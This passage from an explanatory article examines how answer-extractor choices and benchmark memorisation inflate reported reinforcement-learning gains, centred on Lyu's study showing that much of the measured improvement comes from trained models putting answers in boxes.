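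Later work has not resolved this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what is in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and that the paper's training problems don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. Even if that is right, the test problems could still have leaked, which is Wu and colleagues' concern.

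Memorisation probably accounts for much of the effect in Qwen models on MATH-500, and nobody has separately measured how much habits and format contribute. Whichever explanation is right, a 20-point gain by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this benchmark is not evidence that a new reward taught the model to reason, unless the gain clearly exceeds what a random reward or a better prompt achieves.

### Same answers, higher score

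The experiments so far used new training runs. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, instead tested models that other teams had already trained and measured how much of their improvement came from the extractor. Most of the tests were outside mathematics, where a higher score after maths training can look like evidence that the model learned to reason more generally.

On a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed, for example, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its reply with a sentence giving the answer as B, 5 m/s. The trained model ends with B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that looks only for boxes marks the base model's answer wrong.

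Lyu scores the same outputs twice, first with an extractor copied from public code and then with one fixed extractor that accepts an answer in a box or in the text. This gives three quantities:

**reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, using the public extractor**

**fixed-extractor gain = the same difference, using the fixed extractor**

**format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain**

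On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the reported gain is 30.6 points with an extractor that looks only for boxes. The fixed-extractor gain is 9.8 points, so the format gain is 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

Other extractors give still different results on these outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH evaluation code, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 points |
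| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box, or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| simple-evals | A line with "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 points |

Even 9.8 points overstates the gain in this case. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but in only 7 of the trained model's. Many of the 56 gave the chosen option on a separate line, a format the extractor doesn't handle. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor got the correct answer from 43 of them, which raises the base model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0% and removes most of the remaining gain. Language models that read a sample of 80 questions found both models 90% accurate. Training may have done almost nothing here except get the model to put its answers in boxes.

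The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from SimpleRL, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. Lyu tested them on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, using one prompt that asked for a boxed answer and one that didn't. The analysis included only the 46 combinations of model pair, benchmark, prompt and extractor where the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read answers from both models about equally often.

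The average reported gain was 22.5 points, while the average gain measured with a fixed extractor was 4.0 points. Format gain made up 82% of the reported gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. It still made up 79% when the prompt clearly asked for a boxed answer.

The format gain for box-only extractors came from the trained models using a box more often. Among outputs with an answer the fixed extractor could read, 58.3% of the trained models' outputs contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. On the free-form maths problems of MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model used a box at least 96% of the time, and the gain was close to zero.

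Even so, gains in maths scores can partly reflect a model learning the expected answer format. Lyu cites *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026), in which Chang, Zhang and Wu found that most of the gain in strictly scored accuracy in the training domain came from closing the gap with leniently scored accuracy. Lyu also cites Xiaomi's observation that its MiMo model mainly adapted to the answer extractor in the first steps of reinforcement learning.

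Since Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two Claude models read 2,720 responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the right answer was, and a third settled disagreements. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, the Claude models agreed with it 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all the responses, they found an answer where the extractor found none, and those answers were more often correct for the trained models. Based on their readings, the format gain was 77% of the reported gain. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has read the responses.

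### How far the 82% applies

The figure depends heavily on Lyu's choice of extractors. Nearly all of the reported gain comes from extractors that look for a box first. Their developers don't use them on these benchmarks, except for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which is used on part of MMLU. That extractor also reads letters in the text, and its format share was 56%. The choice of cases matters less, since including every case with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share only to 75%.

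Lyu wrote both main prompts, and a different prompt produced a much lower format share. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the share was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% under the main prompts. The pilot's base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs. Most of the trained model's advantage came from giving an answer at all, which the fixed extractor counts as a real gain. A format reward seems to have taught something similar to the smaller model in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The format share therefore misses part of the effect of training on format, because it covers only answers that the base model had already stated.

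The SimpleRL team reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU after training. On Lyu's outputs from the prompt that asks for a box, the base and trained models score 53.6% and 57.4% with the fixed extractor, and 24.0% and 55.8% with a box-only one. The trained model scores about the same in all three cases, and almost all of the variation is in the base model's score. This pattern is consistent with a format gain in the published figure. But the SimpleRL team used its own prompt and settings, and its scoring program was based on the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which shows a loss of 12.2 points on Lyu's outputs. Lyu's results therefore aren't an estimate for any published score, and only the original outputs could show whether format contributed to the published gain.

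The result did not hold for Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with a method called DAPO, the one larger pair with enough data. Format gain made up 2.1% of the reported gain, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before running this test, Lyu said that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model already used one 99.2% of the time, so training had little to change. Without that request, the format gain was near zero partly by coincidence. The MATH extractor, which reads only boxed answers, could read at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 12% to 19% of the trained model's, and it measured gains of about 10 to 12 points. The fixed extractor could read most of the outputs and measured gains of about the same size, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. The 32B pair also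 differs from the smaller pairs in its training method and developer, so model size may not be the reason for the different result.

A fixed extractor can also understate a model's accuracy after training. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, measured accuracy fell 19 points after training because the trained model put its answers in places the extractor doesn't check. Among the outputs the extractor could parse, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after.

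Lyu recommends reporting how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's outputs, which a team can measure before training. In the main result, the extractor that found answers in the most base-model outputs also showed the smallest format share, but this pattern is based on only a few combinations of model and extractor.
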